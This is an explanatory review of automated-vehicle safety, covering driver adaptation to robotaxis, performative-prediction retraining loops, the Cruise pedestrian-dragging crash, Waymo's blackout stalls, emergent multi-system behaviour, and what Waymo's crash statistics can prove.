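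*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US government agency NHTSA, found no clear effect. It covered 48 trips on Maryland highways in 2019 in a partially automated Cadillac. The car looked ordinary on some trips, and on others it had a fake sensor pod on the roof, "self-driving" written on its sides and an illuminated sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". A researcher supervised the car throughout, keeping their hands out of sight when the automation was steering.

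| Appearance | Cut-ins with a gap under 0.6 seconds | Drivers who tailgated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 75 of 675 (11.1%) |
| Self-driving, sign OFF | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) |
| Self-driving, sign ON | 59 of 414 (14.3%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) |

Neither behaviour differed significantly between the ordinary and the "self-driving" appearance, but the study was too small to exclude a modest effect. With both signs combined, close cut-ins were 1.6 percentage points more common in front of the labelled car, and the data are compatible with anything from about 2 points fewer to 5 points more. Drivers tailgated significantly less when the sign read ON than when it read OFF, the opposite of what would be expected if drivers were exploiting self-driving cars. However, this was one of many comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

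The label did affect drivers in other ways. About 30% of passing drivers stared at the labelled car for more than two seconds, compared with 3% for the ordinary one, and some took photographs. Drivers also took longer to pass the labelled car and were nearly twice as likely to move a lane further away (4.8% against 2.5%). A car can therefore distract the drivers around it by looking unusual. This is a small risk migration, though it should fade as such cars become familiar.

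These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Almost none of the Maryland drivers can have met an automated car before, so Jenness and colleagues measured a first impression, whereas the theory is that people learn to take advantage of such cars. Waymo's recordings come from cities such as Phoenix and San Francisco, where drivers may already have seen the cars in traffic. A better test would follow drivers in one city from the first week of a robotaxi service.

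### Closer following behind automated cars

Most research on following finds that drivers leave less room behind an automated car, even though they gain nothing from its readiness to yield. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several of these studies. In one field experiment, drivers felt more comfortable behind an automated Chevrolet Bolt than behind a human driver and kept shorter headways (the time or distance to the vehicle ahead). Other studies found both shorter headways and steadier driving. One group of researchers doubted the Bolt result and argued that people respond to their trust in the technology, regardless of how the car in front behaves.

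Headways can also shrink without drivers becoming bolder. Behind a car that keeps a steady speed, the gap varies less, so a driver can follow more closely on average without the smallest gap getting any smaller. *Beyond behavioural change* tested three explanations for the shorter headways using data from Lyft's automated cars, and found that all three contributed. Uniform, stable driving was important for making the shorter headways reliable.

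Researchers can also mistake a change in the mix of vehicles for a change in driver behaviour. Suppose drivers have always followed one type of vehicle more closely than another. If the first type becomes more common, the average gap falls even though no driver behaves differently. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) sets out to separate this effect from real adaptation around automated trucks.

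Drivers may also imitate the automated vehicles around them. In *Driver behavioural adaptations*, people drove the same simulated route three times with different shares of automated vehicles, and followed more closely when there were more of them. The researchers had programmed those vehicles to keep short headways, so the participants may have copied them, as the drivers in the Leeds simulator copied their own car after it had followed closely.

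Drivers also differ in how they respond to automated vehicles. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) found that a larger share of automated vehicles led some types of driver to make more aggressive decisions but had no significant effect on defensive drivers. An average gap can therefore hide large changes in a minority of drivers.

Closer following should eventually lead to more rear-end crashes, but so far it has not. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that other drivers hit Waymo's driverless cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones.

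### Exploitation or accurate updating

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps in front of the Waymo car. Some drivers may deliberately take a gap they would not take in front of a human driver, because they know the car will yield. Others may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, and now see less risk in a short gap.

The second group may well be right. The median speed of those who cut in front of the Waymo car was 51.7 km/h, and at that speed a car covers two metres in 0.14 seconds. If the automated car starts to brake that much sooner than a typical human driver, the shorter gap leaves the same margin as the longer one did. In Evans's terms, drivers would then have used up the whole benefit of the car's faster reactions, but the manoeuvre would be no more dangerous than before. As with steering guidance, though,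 the margin exists only while the technology works. Drivers who get used to shorter gaps may also cut in just as closely in front of human drivers, who react more slowly.

Exploiters can be just as accurate in expecting the car to brake, but they differ in being willing to impose the burden of the manoeuvre on the car and its passengers. Researchers therefore cannot tell the two apart by asking whether drivers judge the car correctly, nor can they do so from a single set of gap measurements. They would need comparisons in which the explanations predict different results.

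| Comparison | If drivers exploit the car's yielding | If drivers rely on its steadiness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance kept *behind* the car | Unchanged | Shorter |
| Braking that a cut-in forces on the car | Harder than before | About the same |
| Gaps after new software makes the car yield less but drive just as steadily | Longer again | Still short |

The evidence on following favours steadiness as at least part of the explanation, because yielding cannot explain those results. Alhuraish and colleagues report that the Waymo car slowed by 2.42 km/h in the two seconds after a cut-in, while human drivers slowed by 1.42 km/h. The difference is tiny and may only mean that the car restores its following distance more promptly than people do. The important measure is how hard the car had to brake to avoid a collision.

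Experiments can also vary what people believe while keeping the car the same. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, 18 people in the Netherlands drove on a closed course with an ordinary car and one that appeared to be automated but had a hidden driver. They accepted smaller gaps in front of the supposedly automated car. The researchers also gave participants positive or negative information about how the car would behave. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* varies appearance and driving style separately in a simulator, so that some people follow a car that looks automated but drives like a person, and others the reverse. Comparing the two effects shows whether people are acting more on a belief about automated cars in general or on how the car in front of them drives.

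The third comparison in the table is probably the most useful, and only the companies can make it easily, because they change their software often and know the date of every release. If a company updated its cars in one city some weeks before those in another, comparing the gaps in the two cities would show how much drivers respond to how readily the cars yield.

### Making the cars more assertive

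A company can design its automated cars to allow for shorter gaps. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars on highways add a buffer of at least 2 metres from traffic in the next lane. This would protect the passengers, but it could also lead other drivers to cut in more often, because a car that keeps more room and slows down sooner gives them more space to cut in and more reason to expect that it will slow down.

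Waymo moved in the other direction. In 2025 it said it aimed to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that were too passive held up traffic and could not cope well with streets as busy as San Francisco's. Critics of the change say that a car that drives more like a person may also pick up people's bad habits. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no driver. The U-turn may have been an ordinary error unrelated to the new style.

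The case for some assertiveness is stronger than the criticism allows, because excessive caution also has risks. Jenness and colleagues mention early reports that other drivers rear-ended automated cars more often, possibly because the cars obeyed the law where people did not expect it. But assertiveness is harder to get right than caution. In the cyclist's game, the cyclist will wait if there is even a 2.7% chance that the car will go. That chance has to be real, though, and no company can program a car to hit about one in forty cyclists who pull out in front of it.

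Soni and Fox (2026) investigated a way around this in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. People dislike a vehicle coming very close even without contact, so a car may be able to get pedestrians to yield by threatening discomfort instead of injury. The controller divides the approach to the crossing point into small boxes and plays a new round of chicken every half-second, with the pedestrian and the vehicle each choosing to go fast or slow. The closer they get, the more likely each is to slow down, but there is always some chance that the vehicle keeps going. The model expresses all values in seconds, so it measures how bad a collision is by how much time a person would give up to avoid it.

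Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small one-seat vehicle. For safety, Soni and Fox limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second and made the pedestrians put one foot on each tile, which slowed them by a similar factor. A passenger could cut the power at any time by releasing a switch. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. Pedestrians became more likely to slow down as they got closer, and the model predicted this pattern well until the last metre.

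The model best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour when it treated a collision as being as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's controller assumed 100 seconds. Three seconds is implausibly low for being run over, but the vehicle was slow, everyone knew that the passenger could stop it, and the model counts an uncomfortable near miss as a collision. The pedestrians were clearly exploiting the passenger's ability to stop the vehicle. The passenger had to make an emergency stop three times, and the pedestrians explained afterwards that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

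To keep the contests even, the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss. Pedestrians were therefore learning while the conditions changed in response to their success. The vehicle did not learn, because its controller used only the current positions and kept no memory of earlier crossings. To study people and machines learning together, researchers would have to let the vehicle revise its estimate of each pedestrian between crossings, test other pedestrians with a vehicle that never changes, and run the experiment long enough to see whether behaviour settles.

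Soni and Fox suggest adjusting the controller to match the values they inferred from pedestrians. But a vehicle that treated a collision as being as bad as losing 3 seconds would drive much more assertively than one that used 100 seconds. Pedestrians would probably respond by behaving more carefully, so the next experiment would produce a different estimate.

### When repeated retraining settles

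*Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses what happens when people react to a model and so change the data it is trained on. In ordinary machine learning, the data stay the same whichever model engineers choose. But an automated car, for example, may use a forecast of how much room other drivers will leave. The forecast affects how the car drives, which affects how much room they leave. The forecast becomes inaccurate, engineers retrain it on new recordings, and the drivers respond to the new version. The process has settled when retraining produces the model already in use, and theorists call such a model performatively stable.

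*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a condition under which this is certain to happen:

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the penalty for errors that training is designed to minimise. γ is the least curvature of the loss as the model changes, so a high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss and so shift the best model. Retraining settles if people react weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model.

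If the forecast is a single number, the average gap in metres, and the loss is half the squared error, then γ and β are both 1. Retraining therefore settles if changing the forecast by one metre changes the gap drivers leave by less than one metre. The table shows two imaginary cities that both start with a forecast of 10 metres, based on human drivers. In both, a lower forecast makes the car slow down earlier, and drivers respond by leaving it less room.

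| Forecast after | Weak response: gap = 3 + 0.5 × forecast | Strong response: gap = 1.5 × forecast − 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |
| 1st retraining | 8.00 m | 9.50 m |
| 2nd retraining | 7.00 m | 8.75 m |
| 3rd retraining | 6.50 m | 7.63 m |
| 4th retraining | 6.25 m | 5.94 m |
| 5th retraining | 6.13 m | 3.41 m |

In the first city ε is 0.5, and the forecast approaches 6 metres. In the second it is 1.5, and the sixth retraining would produce a gap below zero, which is impossible. Long before then, the cars would be stopping constantly or the engineers would have stepped in. The changes in the second city grow with each retraining (0.5, 0.75, 1.13 metres), while those in the first halve. A company that looked only at the size of the latest change would wrongly judge the second city safer after one retraining, because the gap there has fallen by half a metre instead of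 two.

*Performative Prediction* shows that engineers can make retraining settle by adding a penalty to the loss. In the second city, suppose they penalise the forecast for moving away from 10 metres as heavily as they penalise its errors. Each new forecast is then halfway between 10 metres and the gap that drivers currently leave, and the forecast settles at 9 metres. Drivers then leave only 8 metres, so the forecast is stable but permanently a metre too optimistic.

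A loop that settles may also settle on a bad outcome. In the first city, drivers who used to leave 10 metres now leave 6, and the model accurately predicts 6. The engineers would see no error to correct, because the loss measures the accuracy of the forecast, not the safety of the gap. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable model can even be the one with the highest loss. In its example, retraining reliably converges on that model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. This can happen because each retraining finds the best model for the data people have just produced, without accounting for how they will respond to the new model.

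Real driving software does not meet the theorem's conditions because it contains neural networks. Their loss is not strongly convex, meaning that it does not curve upward everywhere around a single best model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can still settle on a stable model under a different assumption about how the data respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case in which no stable model exists. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying questions than for judging any particular car.

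Above all, it makes ε a quantity to measure, and researchers could do so with the same staggered software releases that could separate exploitation from updating. ε probably differs between drivers, since defensive drivers may hardly respond while aggressive ones respond strongly. It may also rise as automated cars become common and people have more chances to learn how they behave. Gaps recorded around Waymo's cars before 2021 show how drivers responded to a more passive car when few people had met one. Engineers who tune today's cars to those gaps would be preparing them for drivers who may since have changed.

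## Why behaviour can differ from what the designers intended

Automated systems can behave in unintended ways even before anyone has adapted to them. Designers may fail to write down everything they want, or a sensible rule may apply in a situation they did not foresee. Parts that each work as designed can also combine badly.

### Intentions that no specification captures

California law requires drivers to "exercise all due care" when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. People can follow this instruction without a definition of due care, but an engineer has to translate it into distances, speeds and probabilities, which leave out some of its meaning. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) calls this difference between intended and specified functionality a "semantic gap". The gap exists because designers' intentions are partly unspoken and ambiguous, and cover more than any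 explicit specification.

Burton and McDermid attribute the gap between intended and actual behaviour partly to the complexity of the system and its environment. They also point out that automation takes over decisions from people without their understanding of the situation. The gap therefore widens at higher levels of automation. A cruise control specification can leave "due care" to the driver, but a level 4 car has no driver to make up for what the engineers left out.

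The gap between intended and actual behaviour also widens when software learns from examples. Nobody can write adequate rules for tasks such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, so engineers use machine learning, supplying recordings and a formula that scores the predictions. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 stops halfway across the road or turns back. Software that always predicts that people will keep walking is right 99.9% of the time. Learning to recognise the exceptions would barely improve its average score, even though the designers most wanted caution in those cases. More recordings would not help much if the proportion stayed the same. The engineers would have to notice the problem and then penalise these errors more heavily.

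Testing may not reveal what the developers' model of the operational design domain leaves out. Developers use that model to judge whether their training and test data are complete, so a situation missing from the model is likely to be missing from both sets of data.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of an intersection. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

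| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the car's lane. The software predicts that she will be out of the way in time, and the car accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
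| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the car does not brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The acceleration at the start illustrates the semantic gap. The learned prediction that the woman would leave the lane in time was correct. But "due care" also means allowing for what might happen next, and Koopman considers speeding up toward someone in a crosswalk inconsistent with California's rules.

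The dragging has a different explanation. Cruise stated in a recall notice filed with NHTSA that its system was designed to "minimize safety risks and other disruption" after a collision, often by pulling over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. Engineers call the stable stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", although the standard that defines the term does not guarantee minimal risk.

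The rule led to the wrong action because the software misjudged the situation. Just before the impact, the car's body largely hid the woman from its laser sensors, which contributed to the software's error about her position. According to Cruise, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. The software stopped the car after detecting abnormal wheel movement, without recognising that anyone was trapped. Otherwise, the car might have dragged the woman as far as 100 feet.

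Engineers hired by Cruise identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman concludes from this that safety analysis must also cover "functional insufficiencies", meaning situations the design cannot handle even when nothing has broken.

Analysts could have identified this hazard without predicting the Nissan's involvement or the rest of the sequence of events, which few would have predicted and Cruise staff described as an "insane hypothetical". People can end up under a car in many ways, so it would have been enough to ask what happens if the car moves while someone is there. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes Cruise's equally general description of the defect, which refers to a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and said that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was.

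Koopman recommends that, after any collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets had encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly. If so, the dragging was a case of risk migration, because a measure to keep streets clear endangered people under the car.

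### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco because they were waiting for help from remote workers. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts.

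In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that traffic signals began to fail around noon without causing notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The local transport authority, SFCTA, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

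Queueing theory explains how such a service can fail suddenly. If a company has 20 remote workers who each need about 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 requests a minute. When 36 requests a minute arrive at random, cars wait about 8 seconds on average. When 44 arrive, less than a quarter more, the backlog grows by four a minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach a worker, more than 40 times the wait at 36 requests a minute.

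This can happen without any change in how the cars or the workers behave. The backlog arises from the fleet and the remote service together, so engineers would not find it by testing one car at one dark signal. It also would not appear in a small power cut if the workers could keep up with the requests.

This explanation relies on Waymo's account, which may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which Waymo's accounts do not mention. A car that had lost its connection could also have been left waiting. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, but at a city hearing the company would not disclose its ratio of assistants to cars. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate whether the surge in requests was enough to cause the delays.

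Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

If the car in the Cruise collision had waited for human confirmation, the pedestrian could have been spared most of the dragging. During the power cut, however, cars waiting for confirmation blocked streets. Human confirmation works well for problems that affect one car at a time, but when one event affects hundreds of cars, they all need the same few people at once. A staff shortage can weaken several safety barriers together in a similar way.

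### The standoff in Austin

Waymo controlled both its cars and its remote service, but a standoff in Austin, Texas, involved cars from three companies. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) includes a video, filmed by pedestrians, of a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, blocking one another. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news item about the video, the cars met on a narrow street with vehicles parked on both sides. The Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab reversed to try to make room and moved back and forth several times, but the cars were still stuck.

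Two automated cars can deadlock even when each follows a sensible rule. Suppose they meet on a narrow street, and each is programmed to reverse into a gap when its way is blocked and try again after five seconds. Both reverse, see a clear road, and return to the middle, where they block each other again. The same rule works well with a human driver, who will wave the car through or go first. It would also work if the other car waited ten seconds. The deadlock occurs because both cars wait for the same time, so a random wait would soon let one of them through.

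The claim that all three cars in Austin were working as designed is only an inference, because the evidence is a video and neither account includes an explanation from the companies. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that one of the Waymos in a second Austin standoff had turned into the wrong lane. Because that car had made an error, the second standoff is weaker evidence that cars can each behave correctly and still produce a bad result.

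The companies could have foreseen that robotaxis might block one another, and Herger mentions earlier standoffs between two of them. It would have been much harder to predict how these three would interact. The Cybercab had opened to the public in Austin only on 4 September 2026, and 凤凰网 describes the city as the only one in the world where all three services operated. Each company can simulate its own software thoroughly, but would need its competitors' software to simulate such a meeting accurately.

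### Robots that gather without instructions to gather

A robot swarm is a group of many fairly simple robots that work without a leader. Its behaviour can differ completely from that of a single robot, even if every robot follows the same short rule.

In a hypothetical system, 20 robots start at two charging stations, ten at each. Once a minute, each robot counts the robots at its station, including itself. If there are n, it moves to the other station with probability 1/n². A station with n robots therefore loses n × 1/n² = 1/n robots a minute on average, so the fuller station loses fewer.

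| Robots at each station | Average departures per minute, fuller station | Average departures per minute, emptier station |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 and 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Eventually a few robots happen to move in the same direction, and the resulting imbalance tends to grow. On average, all 20 are at one station after about an hour and a half, and from then on they are all together about 95% of the time. Nothing in the program refers to gathering, and chance determines where they gather.

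An engineer who tested a single robot (n = 1) would instead see it move every minute and never settle. If the designers wanted robots at both ends of a warehouse, one end would usually be empty even though every robot followed its program correctly.

### What simulation reveals in air traffic

The group behaviour of the 20 robots can be calculated by hand, but air traffic usually requires simulation because people and equipment react at varying times and with different information. Blom and colleagues give the example of a pilot who is told to climb to 31,000 feet but hears and enters 32,000. The flight computer levels the aircraft off at 32,000 feet, where the controller may have placed another aircraft. Everything after the first mistake works properly, and nobody notices the discrepancy until the aircraft passes 31,000 feet. In a study of air traffic hazards, a model of such unnoticed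 discrepancies captured 41% of the hazards, compared with 20% for a model of technical configurations and failures.

Interactions can also make a design safer than its parts suggest. Blom and colleagues describe a proposal to let pilots keep their aircraft apart using onboard equipment instead of instructions from a controller. Researchers had long disagreed about whether this would be safe in dense traffic. Pilots had done well with it in flight simulators, but mid-air collisions are too rare, at about one in a billion flight hours, for those results to settle the question.

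A computer can estimate the probability of such rare events by splitting them into stages. It first simulates ordinary traffic until some aircraft come fairly close. It then runs many copies of those situations to see how often the aircraft come closer still, and repeats this until some collide. If there are four stages and 1% of runs complete each one, the probability of a collision is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100 million, but each stage only requires simulating an event with a 1 in 100 chance.

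The simulated design had a planning layer and a tactical layer. In the planning layer, aircraft broadcast their intended routes and revised them until no two conflicted. The tactical layer changed an aircraft's course at short notice if a conflict remained. In traffic three times as dense as in a busy area in 2005, aircraft rarely came much closer than the required 5 nautical miles, even without the extra buffer that planners normally add.

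Neither layer could have produced the sharp fall in close encounters alone. The fall disappeared when the researchers simulated the design without a properly working planning layer. An earlier study of planning alone had found that large errors in wind forecasts reduced separation by about 3 nautical miles. With both layers, they reduced it by about 1 nautical mile. The tactical layer handled the conflicts left over from planning better than the designers had expected, so an analyst who assessed the layers separately would have underrated the design.

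These results come from a model, and real pilots may behave differently. In the simulation, the benefit of the interaction ended at about 4.3 nautical miles. Below that distance, the probability of a close encounter hardly fell any further because it depended on how often the onboard equipment failed, which engineers can study with conventional reliability analysis.

### Whether "emergent" is only a name for poor analysis

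A company that calls a failure emergent may seem to be saying that nobody could have foreseen it. Waymo told the commission that the power cut was a "novel challenge", but Axios argues that malfunctioning traffic lights should be routine for self-driving cars. Koopman, writing about the Cruise collision, warns that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

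Almost any failure looks foreseeable afterwards, so it is fairer to ask whether analysts could have raised the right question beforehand and what they would have needed to answer it.

| Case | Question to ask beforehand | What could have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision | What if someone is under the car when it pulls over? | Analysis on paper and a test with a dummy |
| Power cut | How many requests will arrive if hundreds of signals fail? | Arithmetic, using the company's own staffing figures |
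| Twenty robots | Which station loses more robots? | A short calculation |
| Runway alert | Will the pilots already have reacted? | Simulation with varying delays |
| Aircraft that keep themselves apart | Can the tactical layer resolve what planning leaves? | Simulation of rare events |
| Austin standoff | How will other companies' cars respond to ours? | Operation on shared streets, or a joint simulation |

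The objection therefore holds for Cruise and Waymo, whose engineers could have found the danger with ordinary methods. Waymo's backlog was still emergent, because it was a property of the whole system, not of any one car. Calling behaviour emergent does not excuse anyone, because emergent behaviour can also be foreseeable.

The objection that more careful analysis would have predicted the behaviour is weaker for the runway alert, which analysts using fault trees had expected to bring a large safety benefit. *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario* (Stroeve, Blom and Bakker, 2013) compared analysis of fixed event sequences with simulation of the interacting people and equipment. The first method requires analysts to list the possible sequences in advance, and even careful analysts cannot list every combination of early and late reactions. Simulation is better analysis,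 but using it requires engineers to choose a different method rather than apply the old one more carefully.

Burton and McDermid define complex systems as those in which knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone would not be enough to predict the emergent behaviour. Taken literally, this definition excludes the runway alert, because the simulation used that knowledge to predict the alert's small benefit. It would be more accurate to say that the designers did not predict the behaviour with the methods they used.

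Even good analysts cannot ask every relevant question. Under the road vehicle standard ISO 21448, developers are expected to look for conditions that expose weaknesses in their system and to argue that the undiscovered ones are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid object that the standard does not explain how to decide what is sufficient. They also want systems to be resilient, meaning able to cope with unforeseen events.

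A car that stays still after any unexplained impact is more resilient in this sense, because its designers do not need to list every way a person can end up underneath it. They would still have to consider what happens when many cars follow the rule at once. In an earthquake, a whole fleet might register impacts and stop in the streets that ambulances need.

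## What testing and driving records can prove about a changing system

Engineers who cannot predict everything a system will do can still put it on the road and count what goes wrong. After enough driving, a low count is good evidence that dangerous behaviour is rare, even if nobody knows what would cause it. But that evidence applies to the system as it was during those miles, and automated cars, their roads and the people around them keep changing.

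### The limit for a record without failures

Suppose a car has the same small probability r of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles with no events, therefore:

95% upper limit on the event rate ≈ 3 / n

If the true rate were above this limit, such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

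Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to automated cars in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years to cover this distance. By 2016, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it was below a limit, would have taken 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before release.

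Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the underlying problem for software in general in 1993. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) summarises their argument that some systems have to be so reliable that failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long to provide enough confidence. To show that mid-air collisions happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340 years without a collision. A system may therefore be far more reliable than testing can demonstrate.

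Waymo has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's figure, mostly while running a public taxi service. To show that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would take well over a century.

### Waymo's record and its human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused.

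Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this last correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%.

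Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. An automated car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as either of them. Dividing the number of human crashes by total human mileage would make the automated car look twice as dangerous as the human drivers. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both automated and human-driven cars.

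The evidence is much stronger for some outcomes than for others. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages, except for the expected number of fatal crashes, which is the human drivers' rate found by Teoh and colleagues multiplied by Waymo's mileage. The ranges account for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
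|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Death | About 6 | Not given separately | – | – |

Chance cannot plausibly explain the first three results. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate outcome because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. As the table shows, with no fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the upper limit would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate of 2.2. With two, the limit would rise to 2.3, and the record would no longer show that the cars were safer than human drivers. This human rate measures a driver's risk of being in a fatal crash, while Kalra and Paddock's measures deaths per mile, so the two are not directly comparable.

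### Disputes over comparability

Teoh and colleagues, at IIHS, checked Waymo's performance by a different method. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 crash descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22% of them, even counting the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% range 60 to 75%).

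The two methods agree less well city by city. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5 of that difference. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive. IIHS also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo because it excluded minor ones. Waymo's cars have a much lower injury crash rate than human drivers in San Francisco by either method, but the exact reduction, 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by IIHS's, depends heavily on the benchmark.

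Roads also differ within an urban area. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they could not adjust for this difference. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

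Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crashes of several companies' driverless cars that were severe enough to compare with police records. Someone was hurt in 28% of these crashes, or 44% when the automated car had people in it, against 66% of comparable human crashes. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes. This is a good argument against the claim that the safety benefit comes mostly from empty seats.

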